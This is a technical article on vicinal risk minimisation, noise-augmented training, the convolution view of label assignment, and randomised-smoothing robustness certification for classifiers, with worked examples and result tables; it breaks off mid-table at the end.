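# Vicinal risk minimisation and smoothing-based robustness certification for classifiers

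## Classifiers, small perturbations and neighbourhood averages

Vicinal risk minimisation and randomised smoothing are machine learning techniques that replace a single input with an average over nearby inputs. Vicinal risk minimisation averages during training, where each training example represents a set of similar inputs with the same label. Randomised smoothing averages when the trained model makes a prediction. The model classifies many noisy copies of the input, and the most frequent class becomes the prediction. The size of the majority determines a distance within which no change to the input can alter that prediction. The vicinity of an input is the set of inputs that count as its neighbours, or a probability distribution over them. Convolution, an operation that blurs a function or a distribution, describes both techniques.

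### Risk and the training set

A classifier is a function that assigns each input x to one of a finite list of classes. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, give the example of a spam filter. The input is an email represented by numbers such as its length and the frequency of certain keywords, and the classes are spam and non-spam. Image classifiers are usually neural networks, which compute a score for every class and return the class with the highest score. A training example consists of an input and a label, which is the input's class.

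A loss function ℓ measures how bad a prediction is. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one. This loss is flat almost everywhere, so gradient methods cannot minimise it. Networks therefore usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class.

The risk of a classifier f is its expected loss on examples from the distribution D that generates the data, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]. Under the zero-one loss the risk is simply the error rate. Since D is unknown, Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, sets out a substitute, empirical risk minimisation: choose the f with the smallest average loss on the n training examples,

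R_emp(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Substituting the empirical risk for the true risk is justified only if the empirical risk approaches the true risk uniformly over all candidate functions. When the training set is small relative to the richness of this set of functions, even zero training error does not guarantee a low error rate on new data.

The empirical risk can also be read as an expectation over a different distribution, as Chapelle, Weston and colleagues point out in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*. This distribution places a point mass (usually written as a Dirac delta) of 1/n on each training example and nothing elsewhere, so what f does between the training points has no effect on the empirical risk. A large network with about as many parameters as there are training examples can therefore minimise the empirical risk by memorising them, as Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) note in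 *mixup*. Vicinal risk minimisation replaces each point mass with a small distribution around the same point.

### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a classifier can fail badly on inputs very close to one it classifies correctly. For every network and every sample they studied, they found a barely perceptible change to the input that made the network misclassify it. They called the altered inputs adversarial examples.

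Random changes of the same size cause far fewer errors. One of their networks classified handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training set to 0%. Gaussian noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors in the same network. Even with noise of size 1, which made the digits hardly readable, accuracy was 51%. An average over a vicinity measures behaviour under random changes, whereas robustness concerns the worst change. Any method that derives a robustness guarantee from an average therefore has to relate the two.

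Measuring a change δ = (δ₁, …, δ_d) to an input with d values requires a norm, and three are in common use. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute values |δᵢ|. The l2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squares. The l∞ norm is the largest single |δᵢ|. An example that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, use for scale shows how much the choice matters. Image files store brightness in steps from 0 to 255; rescale these to run from 0 to 1, and compare two changes:

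| Change to the image | l1 | l2 | l∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value by 255 steps | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 values by 8 steps each | 31.4 | 0.99 | 0.031 |

In l2 the two changes are almost the same size. In l∞ the single-value change is about 32 times larger, and in l1 it is about 31 times smaller. Guarantees in different norms are therefore not directly comparable. Images in the CIFAR-10 benchmark have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all, so an l∞ limit of 8/255 allows changes with an l2 norm of up to 1.74.

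The best-known adversarial example uses an l∞ perturbation. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes a photograph that the network GoogLeNet classified as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After each pixel value was shifted by .007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, the network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

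Their explanation needs only a linear function. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average magnitude m. Shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn. The l∞ norm of the shift is ε however large n is, so with enough inputs, invisible shifts add up to a large change in the score. If the signs of the shifts are random, their effects mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by closer to εm√n.

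By the same arithmetic, training on random noise should be a poor defence against worst-case changes, and Goodfellow and colleagues found that it was. An undefended network of one type misclassified 89.4% of adversarial digits. After training with random noise of the same l∞ size as the attack, the error rate was 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

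### Surviving attacks and holding a proof

Robust accuracy is the share of examples that a classifier gets right at the input and at every point in its vicinity. At radius zero, it equals ordinary accuracy. At any larger radius, the vicinity has too many points to check one by one, so robust accuracy must be estimated in one of two indirect ways.

An attack searches the vicinity for an adversarial example. If it finds one, the classifier is not robust at that input. A failed search doesn't prove robustness, because a better search might succeed, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. A certificate is a computed guarantee that the prediction is constant throughout the vicinity. Certified accuracy, the share of test examples with a correct prediction and a certificate of at least the stated radius, is a lower bound on robust accuracy. For example, suppose a classifier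 gets 90 of 100 test images right, and of those 90, an attack succeeds on 30 and certificates cover 45. Robust accuracy then lies between 45% and 60%, because the status of the other 15 images is unknown.

Defences divide in the same way. Adversarial training is the main empirical defence. At each step, an attack searches for the most damaging change within the allowed radius, and the network trains on the result. *Contract And Conquer* (2026), a paper on attacking models through queries alone, credits adversarial training methods with the strongest empirical robustness. But *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that the search finds only an approximate worst case, so the training minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) describes an arms race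 in which new attacks kept defeating the latest empirical defence.

An exact certification method determines whether an adversarial example exists within the radius, but this problem is NP-complete for standard networks, so the computation can become infeasible as networks grow. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that exact methods had not scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations. Conservative methods need less computation, but they sometimes fail to certify an input where the classifier is in fact robust.

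A certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, so a classifier that is wrong at an input can have a valid certificate that it stays wrong everywhere within the radius. Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certifiability do not imply each other. A network can resist every change within the radius even if nobody can prove it. Conversely, the distance to the decision boundary of a two-class linear classifier can be computed exactly, as |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂, but may still be tiny.

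### Convolution and the Gaussian distribution function

Convolution replaces each value of a function by a weighted average of the values nearby. The weights come from a vicinity kernel v, a probability density over displacements t. For a function g on a line,

(g * v)(x) = ∫ g(x − t) v(t) dt.

The simplest choice is a box kernel, which gives equal weight to all displacements of size up to ε and no weight to larger ones. With ε = 0.5, the box has height 1 and runs from −0.5 to 0.5. Let g be a step function that is 0 to the left of zero and 1 to the right. The convolved value at x is the fraction of the window from x − 0.5 to x + 0.5 that lies to the right of zero. This fraction is 0 at x = −0.5, 0.25 at −0.25, 0.5 at zero, 0.75 at 0.25 and 1 from 0.5 onwards, so the convolution replaces the jump with a linear ramp.

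Convolution also spreads out the probability in a distribution. Suppose two training inputs, at 2 and 2.6, each have a point mass of one half. Convolving this distribution with the same box gives a density of 0.5 from 1.5 to 2.1, 1 from 2.1 to 2.5, where the two boxes overlap, and 0.5 from 2.5 to 3.1. The total probability is still 1, but some of it now lies between the two inputs.

A Gaussian kernel weights displacements by a bell curve with a chosen standard deviation σ, so near neighbours count most and distant ones count a little. Convolving the step with this kernel gives a smooth S-shaped curve, Φ(x/σ). Here Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function, so Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most z. For example, Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(1) ≈ 0.841 and Φ(2) ≈ 0.977. Chapelle and colleagues use this calculation, with a step from −1 to 1,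 to show that vicinal training of a linear classifier is very close to an older method, logistic classification with a constraint on the weights.

The inverse function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to a number of standard deviations. Suppose a decision boundary lies to the left of an input, the noise has σ = 0.5, and 97.7% of noisy copies stay on the input's side. The distance to the boundary is then 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.977), or about 1. Randomised smoothing obtains its certified radius from the same kind of conversion. Φ⁻¹ grows without limit as the probability approaches 1, but it grows slowly, from 1.28 at 90% to 2.33 at 99% and 3.09 at 99.9%.

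### The best possible classifier

Some errors come from the data, and no classifier can avoid them. Zhang and Sun show a photograph that looks like a cat but could equally be the back of a dog. If the picture does not contain enough information to tell which it is, more training will not help. The labelling function represents this uncertainty by giving the probability p(k | x) of each class k at each input x. Where labels are certain, these probabilities are all 0 or 1.

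The Bayes classifier returns the most probable class at every input. It is wrong at x with probability 1 − max p(k | x), where the maximum is over the classes k. The average of this probability over the data distribution is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can reach. For two equally common classes on a line, with Gaussian distributions of standard deviation 1 centred at −1 and 1, the best boundary is at zero. The classifier mislabels the points of each class that fall on the other side of this boundary, so the Bayes error is Φ(−1), about 15.9%. If the classes do not overlap, the Bayes error is zero, however intricate the boundary between them. For real images the distribution is unknown, so researchers can only estimate the Bayes error from samples.

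### Where the averaging happens

Averaging can be applied to the training inputs, the training labels, the classifier's output or the data distribution, and a method's name does not reliably indicate which.

Noise-augmented training adds random noise to each training input and keeps the label, which Zhang and colleagues identify as vicinal risk minimisation with a Gaussian vicinity. Label smoothing leaves the input unchanged and moves a little of the target probability from the labelled class to the others. Mixup blends two training inputs and their labels in the same proportion. Randomised smoothing acts on the outputs of an existing base classifier, returning the class it predicts most often when noise is added to the query. Convolving the data distribution D with the vicinity kernel v gives the distribution D * v, whose Bayes error Zhang and Sun use to study how accurate a robust classifier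 could be.

Label smoothing and randomised smoothing have little in common except the word "smoothing". Label smoothing changes the training targets and produces a network that classifies each input in one pass, without a certificate. Randomised smoothing needs many passes per input and can start from a network trained in any way. Noise-augmented training is easier to confuse with randomised smoothing because both may add the same Gaussian noise to the same images, but adding noise only during training gives no guarantee about the resulting network.

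The operations on the data and on the output are connected, because the error rate of a base classifier on D * v equals the average, over the original examples, of the probability that it errs when noise from the kernel v perturbs the input. Every misclassified noisy copy adds to this error rate. A smoothed classifier instead takes a majority vote over the copies, so it can be right at an input even when the base classifier misclassifies 40% of them.

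## Vicinal risk: training on neighbourhoods instead of points

Vapnik outlined vicinal risk minimisation in 1999, in the second edition of *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*, and Chapelle and colleagues developed it a year later. Point masses on the training inputs are a crude estimate of the distribution that produced them. Chapelle and colleagues replace the point mass at each xᵢ with a density P_{xᵢ} around xᵢ, keep the label yᵢ, and choose the function f that minimises the vicinal risk

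R_vic(f) = (1/n) Σ ∫ ℓ(f(x), yᵢ) dP_{xᵢ}(x).

*Generalization Bounds for Vicinal Risk Minimization Principle* (Zhang, Hsieh and Tao, 2018) describes two densities that Vapnik suggested: a uniform distribution over all points within some distance of xᵢ, and a Gaussian centred at xᵢ. If the density has the same shape around every example, it is a single vicinity kernel v shifted to each example. For a Gaussian kernel of width σ, the integral is the average loss over noisy copies xᵢ + ε, where the components of ε are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

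For a neural network this integral usually has no closed form, so noise-augmented training approximates it by random sampling. In *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training with Noise*, Koistinen and Holmstrom generate each noisy copy by picking a training example at random and adding fresh noise to its input.

### Two routes to generalisation

Under empirical risk minimisation, only a limit on the capacity, or richness, of the function class protects against memorising the training set. Chapelle and colleagues argue that vicinal training can succeed in two ways. If the class has small capacity, a poor density estimate does little harm. Empirical risk minimisation, for example, can give good results with a very naive estimate. If the density estimate is close to the truth, capacity matters much less, and even the set of all possible functions can give a good solution.

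The second claim is simple to justify for a loss between 0 and 1. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. A function's risks under the two distributions differ by at most this distance, however complicated the function is. A low vicinal risk therefore guarantees a low true risk when the density estimate is close to the true distribution. Such an estimate is hard to get for images, because kernel density estimation needs rapidly growing amounts of data as the number of dimensions rises. The limits of the function class therefore still matter a great deal for images.

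### Linear functions: ridge regression and support vector machines

For linear functions the integral can be worked out exactly. Take the squared loss (f(x) − y)² and f(x) = w·x + b. Noise changes the prediction by w·ε, which has mean zero and variance σ²‖w‖². When the square is expanded, the cross term averages to zero, which leaves

E[(w·(xᵢ + ε) + b − yᵢ)²] = (w·xᵢ + b − yᵢ)² + σ²‖w‖².

Averaging over the examples gives R_vic = R_emp + σ²‖w‖². This is the cost function of ridge regression, a standard method that keeps the weights small. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) stresses that the correspondence is exact for linear regression. The added term depends only on the mean and variance of the noise, so uniform noise with the same mean and variance has the same effect. For example, if the training inputs are −1 and 1, with targets −1 and 1, the best slope without noise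 is 1. With noise, the best slope minimises (w − 1)² + σ²w², which gives w = 1/(1 + σ²), or 0.8 at σ = 0.5.

For classification, let the labels be −1 and 1, and let the classifier return the sign of w·x + b. Scale w to length 1, so that dᵢ = yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) is the distance from xᵢ to the decision boundary, with a minus sign if xᵢ is on the wrong side. Only the component of the noise at right angles to the boundary can carry a copy across it. This component is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in any number of dimensions, so the classifier gets a fraction Φ(−dᵢ/σ) of the copies wrong. Under the zero-one loss, therefore,

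R_vic(w, b) = (1/n) Σ Φ(−dᵢ/σ).

The flat steps of the zero-one loss have become smooth S-shaped curves, which gradient methods can minimise. Dividing w and b by σ gives the equivalent problem of minimising the average of Φ(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)) subject to ‖w‖ = 1/σ, so a wider kernel means smaller weights. This is the constrained logistic classifier of the previous section with a slightly different curve shape.

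Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, had already used the same calculation inside a network with a linear output and one hidden layer, whose units apply Φ to a weighted sum of the inputs. Adding Gaussian noise to the inputs has exactly the same effect on a hidden unit's average output as dividing its weights and threshold by √(1 + σ²‖w‖²). In a test with two inputs and three hidden units, rescaling the weights took a few seconds, while averaging 2,000 noisy samples at each grid point took about 20 hours on a 1992 personal computer. The root-mean-square difference between the two results was 0.0145. Rescaling gives the average output, but the vicinal risk is an average loss, which for the squared loss also includes the variance of the output under noise.

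When the data are separable, meaning that some linear boundary divides the classes perfectly, the boundary that minimises the vicinal risk approaches that of a hard-margin support vector machine (SVM) as the kernel narrows (σ tends to zero). In its basic form, an SVM is a linear classifier whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The hard-margin version requires every training example to be on the correct side, which is possible only for separable data.

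This happens because Φ(−d/σ) falls so quickly with distance when σ is small. If one example is at distance 1 from the boundary and another is at distance 1.2, the nearer one contributes about 1.4 times as much to the vicinal risk at σ = 1, about 290 times as much at σ = 0.2, and about four billion times as much at σ = 0.1. With a small σ, the nearest examples account for almost all of the risk, and the only way to reduce it is to move the boundary away from them. With a larger σ, every example has some influence on the boundary.

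Setting σ to zero gives a different result from letting it shrink towards zero. Suppose the training set has one example of class −1 at 0 and one of class 1 at 4. At σ = 0, every threshold between 0 and 4 has zero risk, so a threshold of 3.9 is as good as one of 2. For every positive σ, however small, the risk is lowest at 2. Chapelle and colleagues use this limit to train an SVM quickly but approximately. They start a logistic classifier with small weights and let gradient descent increase them slowly. Since ‖w‖ = 1/σ, larger weights correspond to a narrower kernel, and stopping training early is similar to choosing σ.

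### Unrestricted functions: the Parzen window classifier

If f may be any function, the vicinal risk can be minimised separately at each x. Under the zero-one loss, the contribution at x is the total kernel weight v(x − xᵢ) of the training examples whose labels differ from f(x), so the best f(x) is the class with the largest total weight. This rule is the Parzen window classifier, a much older method that uses every training example and gives more weight to those near x.

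The kernel width now determines everything that the function class determined before. Suppose class A has one training example, at 0, class B has two, at 1 and 1.5, and the input is 0.4. With a Gaussian kernel of width 0.2, the relative weights are 0.135 for A and 0.011 for B, so the prediction is A. With a width of 1, they are 0.92 and 1.38, so the prediction is B.

Koistinen and Holmstrom derive the equivalent result for the squared loss, where the best f is a kernel-weighted average of the labels. A flexible enough network, trained for long enough on noisy copies, should therefore approach this average. They compared a network trained on noisy copies with the kernel average on an artificial problem with two equally common Gaussian classes in four dimensions. One class had standard deviation 1, the other had standard deviation 2, and their centres were 2.32 apart. The Bayes error was 11.6%.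 The network had 44 weights, and the error rates are averages over 25 repetitions.

| Training examples | Network, no noise | Network, with noise | Kernel average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 28.1% | 18.9% | 20.1% |
| 88 | 26.4% | 16.3% | 18.2% |
| 176 | 21.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |

Training with noise removed more than half of the avoidable error at every training set size. The noisy network also did slightly better than the kernel average, perhaps because its limited size ruled out some poor solutions. The kernel average did better at fitting a sine curve to 40 noisy points, with a mean squared error of 0.0045, compared with 0.0104 for the network trained with noise and 0.0218 for the plain network. In both tasks, the width was chosen by leaving out each training example in turn and checking how well a density estimate from the others predicted it. Koistinen and Holmstrom warn that the noise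 level "cannot be selected blindly".

### Noise as a penalty on slope

Real networks lie between linear functions and unrestricted ones. A Taylor expansion shows what small noise does to them. To second order,

f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ε·∇f(x) + ½ εᵀH(x)ε,

where ∇f is the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives. Substituting this into the squared loss and averaging over the noise gives

(f(x) − y)² + σ²‖∇f(x)‖² + σ²(f(x) − y) Δf(x),

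plus terms of order σ⁴. Here Δf is the sum of the second derivatives of f with respect to each input. The middle term penalises steep slopes. The last term is harder to interpret, because it can be negative without limit, so nobody could safely minimise this expression directly.

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that the last term has no effect on the solution at this order. Without noise, the squared loss is smallest when f(x) equals the average target at x. Small noise shifts the best f(x) by an amount of order σ², so the average of f(x) − y over the targets at x is also of order σ², even if individual errors are large. The last term is therefore of order σ⁴. Minimising the noisy loss thus gives the same f, to this order, as minimising the ordinary loss plus σ² times the average of ‖∇f‖². Penalties on squared derivatives are called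 Tikhonov regularisers. For a linear function, ∇f = w and the second derivatives are zero, so the result is ridge regression.

The argument requires the noise to be small, with mean zero and uncorrelated components of equal variance. It also assumes a large data set and a network flexible enough to represent the average target at every x. If the network is too small to do so, a systematic error persists and the curvature term remains.

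Bishop also derives the penalty for the cross-entropy loss. For two classes and a predicted probability p, it is ½σ²‖∇p‖²/(p(1 − p)). Networks usually compute p by applying the logistic function to a score a, so the penalty equals ½σ²p(1 − p)‖∇a‖². For a given slope of the score, the penalty is therefore largest at p = 0.5, where the network is undecided, and about 25 times smaller at p = 0.99.

Leen (1995), in *From Data Distributions to Regularization in Invariant Learning*, treats changes other than added noise, such as rotating or shifting an image. If g(x) is the transformed input and the target stays the same, the squared loss splits exactly into three parts:

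(y − f(x))² + (f(x) − f(g(x)))² + 2(y − f(x))(f(x) − f(g(x))).

The first term is the ordinary loss, the second penalises any change in the output, and the third is a correlation between the two kinds of error. The third term vanishes on average if f does not change under the transformation, or if f(x) equals the average target at x. All of this holds for transformations of any size. For small transformations, Leen recovers a gradient penalty along the directions in which the transformation moves the input. Bishop's result is the special case of random shifts in every direction. The penalty's strength equals the transformation's variance. Leen adds that the equivalence concerns only the optimal weights, so the two methods may behave differently during training. The equivalence also fails for large variances, where the terms of order σ⁴ are no longer negligible.

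How small the noise must be depends on the network. Grandvalet and colleagues (1997), in *Noise Injection*, found that the quality of the Taylor approximation depends on how smooth the network is overall. If the network's output oscillates over distances shorter than σ, the slope at a training point is a poor guide to the average behaviour nearby. An (1996), in *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*, describes the penalties from input noise as related to, but distinct from, the usual regularisers. In An's simulations, input noise improved generalisation on a regression problem and a classification problem, while weight noise helped only with classification.

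An inequality avoids the Taylor expansion altogether. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Generalization in Evolutionary Feature Construction for Symbolic Regression*, use the fact that

(y − f(x + ε))² ≤ 2(y − f(x))² + 2(f(x) − f(x + ε))²

for noise of any size. The first term on the right is twice the ordinary loss, and the second measures how much the output changes under noise. Minimising both therefore keeps the vicinal risk low, and a separate weight on each term lets the user trade accuracy against smoothness. The price is precision, since the right-hand side can be well above the actual loss.

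### The first experiments

Chapelle and colleagues tested vicinal training on two data sets. They also tried adaptive kernel widths, giving each training example its own σᵢ. The idea comes from density estimation, where a wide kernel is safer in sparse regions and a narrow one captures more detail in dense regions.

The first data set was the Wisconsin breast cancer data, with 589 examples of 30 measurements each. All the classifiers were linear. Each example's adaptive width was the average distance to its five closest training examples, multiplied by a factor shared by all examples. Cross-validation, which tests each setting on held-out parts of the training data, selected this factor and the other settings. The comparison included a soft-margin SVM, which allows some examples on the wrong side of the margin. The error rates are averages over 100 runs.

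| Classifier | 10 training examples | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-margin SVM | 11.3% | 8.3% | 6.3% | 5.4% |
| Soft-margin SVM | 11.1% | 7.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Vicinal, fixed width | 10.8% | 6.9% | 5.2% | 3.9% |
| Vicinal, adaptive width | 9.6% | 6.6% | 4.8% | 3.7% |

A fixed width improved on the soft-margin SVM by only 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points. With adaptive widths, the advantage fell from 1.5 points with 10 training examples to 0.3 points with 80. The averages come without a measure of spread, so the smallest differences may be noise.

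The second task was to separate handwritten ones from all other digits in MNIST, with a test set of 5,000 ones and 5,000 other digits. Chapelle and colleagues used a single linear unit with a sigmoid output and stopped training early, as described above. An example's kernel width affects only the steepness of its loss curve Φ(−dᵢ/σᵢ), so they implemented adaptive widths by giving each example its own slope. They based each width on the distance that contained the nearest 0.5% of the other training examples.

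| Classifier | 250 ones and 250 other digits in training | 500 of each | 1,000 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-margin SVM | 3.34% | 3.11% | 2.94% |
| Vicinal, fixed slope | 2.79% | 2.47% | 2.08% |
| Vicinal, adaptive slope | 2.54% | 2.27% | 1.96% |

With the largest training set, vicinal training with adaptive slopes made a third fewer errors than the hard-margin SVM. However, the comparison didn't include a soft-margin SVM, and on the cancer data much of the improvement came from softening the margin alone. Adapting the slopes avoided 25 errors out of a possible 10,000 with the smallest training set and 12 with the largest. As with the cancer data, adapting the width helped most when examples were scarce.

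A third experiment added unlabelled data. The vicinal loss of an unlabelled point measures how often the classifier's prediction for noisy copies differs from its prediction for the point itself, so minimising this loss favours boundaries in sparsely populated regions. The two classes were equally common and had Gaussian distributions with standard deviation 1 and centres at −1.6 and 1.6. With 20 labelled points and the best kernel widths, the reported error fell from 5.0% to 4.3% when 100 unlabelled points were added. Both figures are below the Bayes error of this problem, which is Φ(−1.6), or about 5.5%, so they cannot be correct for the problem described.

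### Neighbours with different labels

Every version of the method assumes that an example's neighbours share its label. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, assume more generally that slightly different inputs should give approximately the same output. Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out that this smoothness assumption may not hold in regression, where targets vary continuously. In the ridge example above, for instance, both training points lie on the line y = x, but keeping each target fixed while the input moves reduces the slope to 0.8.

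In classification, labels are constant over regions, so the premise that nearby inputs share a label fails only near a boundary. Suppose inputs are uniformly distributed between −3 and 3, with class B between −0.5 and 0.5 and class A everywhere else. The classes don't overlap, so a perfect classifier exists. Assume unlimited training data, and replace each example with copies that keep its label and are spread uniformly within a distance ε of it. The perfect classifier's vicinal risk is the share of copies that land in the other class's region. A classifier that always returns A is wrong on one copy in six for any ε.

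| ε | Vicinal risk of the perfect classifier | Vicinal risk of always returning A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 1.2 | 19.4% | 16.7% |

At ε = 0.75 many copies have the wrong label, but the perfect classifier still minimises the vicinal risk over all possible functions. The mislabelled copies are in the minority everywhere, so they raise the risk without moving the boundary. Once ε exceeds 1, copies of class A outnumber copies of class B even at the centre of B's interval. The classifier that minimises the vicinal risk then never predicts class B, and the true error rises from zero to 16.7%. More data would not reduce this error, because the kernel causes it.

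A small group of examples surrounded by another class is the most vulnerable to a wide kernel. Adaptive widths protect it only partly, because the rules that Chapelle and colleagues used depend on the distances to nearby training examples and ignore their labels. These rules widen the kernel where data are sparse, which is also where the training set contains the least information about the position of the boundary.

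Changing the shape of the kernel is another option. For images of characters, Chapelle and colleagues describe densities stretched along the directions of small shifts and rotations, which change many pixels but not the character. This still assumes that points within the neighbourhood share a label, which fails if the rotation is large enough to turn a 6 into a 9.

### Generalisation bounds

Zhang, Hsieh and Tao aimed to supply the theory that was missing in 2000. They bound the largest amount by which the true risk of any function in the class can exceed its vicinal risk. This gap comes partly from the finite sample, which also affects empirical risk minimisation, and partly from the kernel, because blurring the true distribution changes a function's risk even with unlimited data.

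For a loss between 0 and 1, their bound holds with probability at least 1 − t and has the form

R(f) − R_vic(f) ≤ 4Ω_v + √(32(log C + log(2/t))/n).

The covering number C measures the capacity of a class of functions, each of which is the difference between a function's loss at one point and its averaged loss around another. C is the expected number of representatives needed so that every member of the class lies within ξ/4 of one of them. Here n must be at least 8/ξ². Ω_v measures the effect of the kernel. Under a further condition, it equals the largest difference, over a countable set of functions, between the true risk and the risk after blurring the true distribution.

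A negative Ω_v makes the bound tighter than the corresponding bound for empirical risk minimisation. If Ω_v is positive, the kernel is unsuitable, but the bound can still be tight when the class has low capacity. Zhang, Hsieh and Tao take this as support for Vapnik's original view that either a good kernel or a small class can be enough.

The further condition requires that, for any two functions in the class, their averaged losses around a point differ by at most λ times the difference between their losses at that point. The covering number of the original class then controls C, and the formula for Ω_v requires λ below 1. The condition implies that two functions with equal loss at a point also have equal averaged losses around it. Linear regression, the simplest special case of the method, violates this. Two lines through the same training point both have zero loss there, but their averaged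 losses are σ² times their squared slopes.

The numerical values are also loose. With 10,000 examples and t = 5%, the square root is 0.11 even for a class that needs only one representative function. If log C is 100, the square root is 0.58, which is a weak constraint on a loss that cannot exceed 1.

A kernel with a negative Ω_v can still be a poor choice. A negative value means that blurring increases the risk of the relevant functions, which Zhang, Hsieh and Tao regard as a useful correction for overfitting. In the interval example with ε = 1.2, the perfect classifier has a true risk of 0 and a vicinal risk of 19.4%. The kernel looks favourable by this measure, yet minimising the vicinal risk selects the worse classifier. The bound limits how far the true risk can exceed the vicinal risk, but it does not show that the function with the lowest vicinal risk has a low true risk.

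A second theorem gives a lower bound of 1 − c₁exp(−c₂τ^(−α)) on the probability that the kernel's effect is favourable for the function that training selects. The constants c₁ and c₂ are unspecified, and the bound approaches 1 as τ shrinks. However, τ is an assumed upper limit on that function's true risk minus its vicinal risk, the gap the theory was meant to bound.

*Invariance Principle Meets Vicinal Risk Minimization* (2024) instead uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. Bounds based on this measure shrink as the number of examples grows, and the paper attributes better generalisation to the larger, augmented training set. This reasoning needs care because noisy copies of one example are not independent draws from the data distribution. If each copy counted as a new example, adding copies would make the bound arbitrarily small for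 any kernel, including one wide enough to eliminate class B.

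## Assigning labels to neighbours as a convolution

In the interval example, class B disappeared because copies of class A outnumbered copies of B even at the centre of B's interval. Convolution lets us make the same comparison at every point, for any distribution and any kernel.

### Spreading each example over its vicinity

Zhang and Sun define label assignment as a change to the joint distribution, which gives the probability of each input-label pair. This change spreads each example's probability evenly over its vicinity, keeping the example's label. If the vicinity contains m inputs, including the example's own, each receives 1/m of the example's probability. Vicinities overlap, so one input can receive labels from several examples, with more probable examples contributing more.

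Suppose the inputs are whole numbers, and the vicinity of each number is the number itself and its two neighbours. An example of class A at 2 has probability 0.3, an example of class B at 3 has probability 0.6, and examples far away have the remaining 0.1.

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A before | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B before | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Class A after | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
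| Class B after | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Before the assignment, input 2 certainly belonged to class A. Afterwards, B is twice as probable there as A.

For continuous inputs, let p(x) be the density of the inputs and p_k(x) = p(k | x) p(x) the joint density of class k. An example at u contributes to x in proportion to v(x − u). Adding up the contributions from every u gives

∫ p_k(u) v(x − u) du = (p_k * v)(x).

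Assigning every example's label to its neighbours therefore convolves each class's density with the same kernel. Together, the new densities form the convolved distribution D * v. Each example keeps its label and total probability, so the class proportions do not change.

The noisy copies in noise-augmented training are samples from D * v. If D is the empirical distribution, the risk on D * v is the vicinal risk.

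### The convolution identity

Chapelle and colleagues observed that blurring the data changes the risk in the same way as blurring the loss function. In symbols, for a function g and an even kernel v,

∫ g(x) (p * v)(x) dx = ∫ (g * v)(x) p(x) dx.

The proof takes two steps. First, write out the convolution on the left, which gives the double integral of g(x) v(x − u) p(u) over u and x. A loss is never negative, so the order of integration does not matter. Second, substitute x = u + t and integrate over t first:

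∫ p(u) [ ∫ g(u + t) v(t) dt ] du.

The expression in brackets is the average of g over the vicinity of u. The definition of convolution has g(u − t) instead of g(u + t), so this average equals the convolution for every g only if v is even, meaning v(t) = v(−t). Gaussian kernels and centred boxes are even. For any other kernel, the right-hand side must use the mirror image v(−t) in place of v(t).

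For example, suppose the kernel v shifts inputs to the right by an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the only example is at 0, and g is 1 to the right of 0.5 and 0 elsewhere. Half of the shifted copies land beyond 0.5, so the left-hand side is 0.5. But (g * v)(0) is the average of g from −1 to 0, which is 0. Replacing v with its mirror image corrects this. Data augmentation that brightens images but never darkens them also has an asymmetric kernel.

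The identity extends to a classifier f if we set g_k(x) = ℓ(f(x), k) for each class k, apply the identity to each p_k, and add the results. Suppose the training set has class A at 2 and class B at 2.6, each with probability one half, the kernel is a box of half-width 0.5, and the classifier's boundary is at 2.3. After convolution, class A has density 0.5 between 2.3 and 2.5, where the classifier returns B, and class B has the same density between 2.1 and 2.3, where it returns A. The error rate on D * v is therefore 0.1 + 0.1, or 20%. On the original data, a fifth of the noisy copies of each example cross the boundary, so the average error rate is also 20%. Testing an image classifier on noisy copies of ordinary test images therefore measures its error on the blurred distribution, with no need to estimate a density in 3,072 dimensions.

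### Three different convolutions

Research on smoothing convolves three different functions with v, and the results are easy to confuse.

| Function convolved with v | Depends on | Result at x |
|---|---|---|
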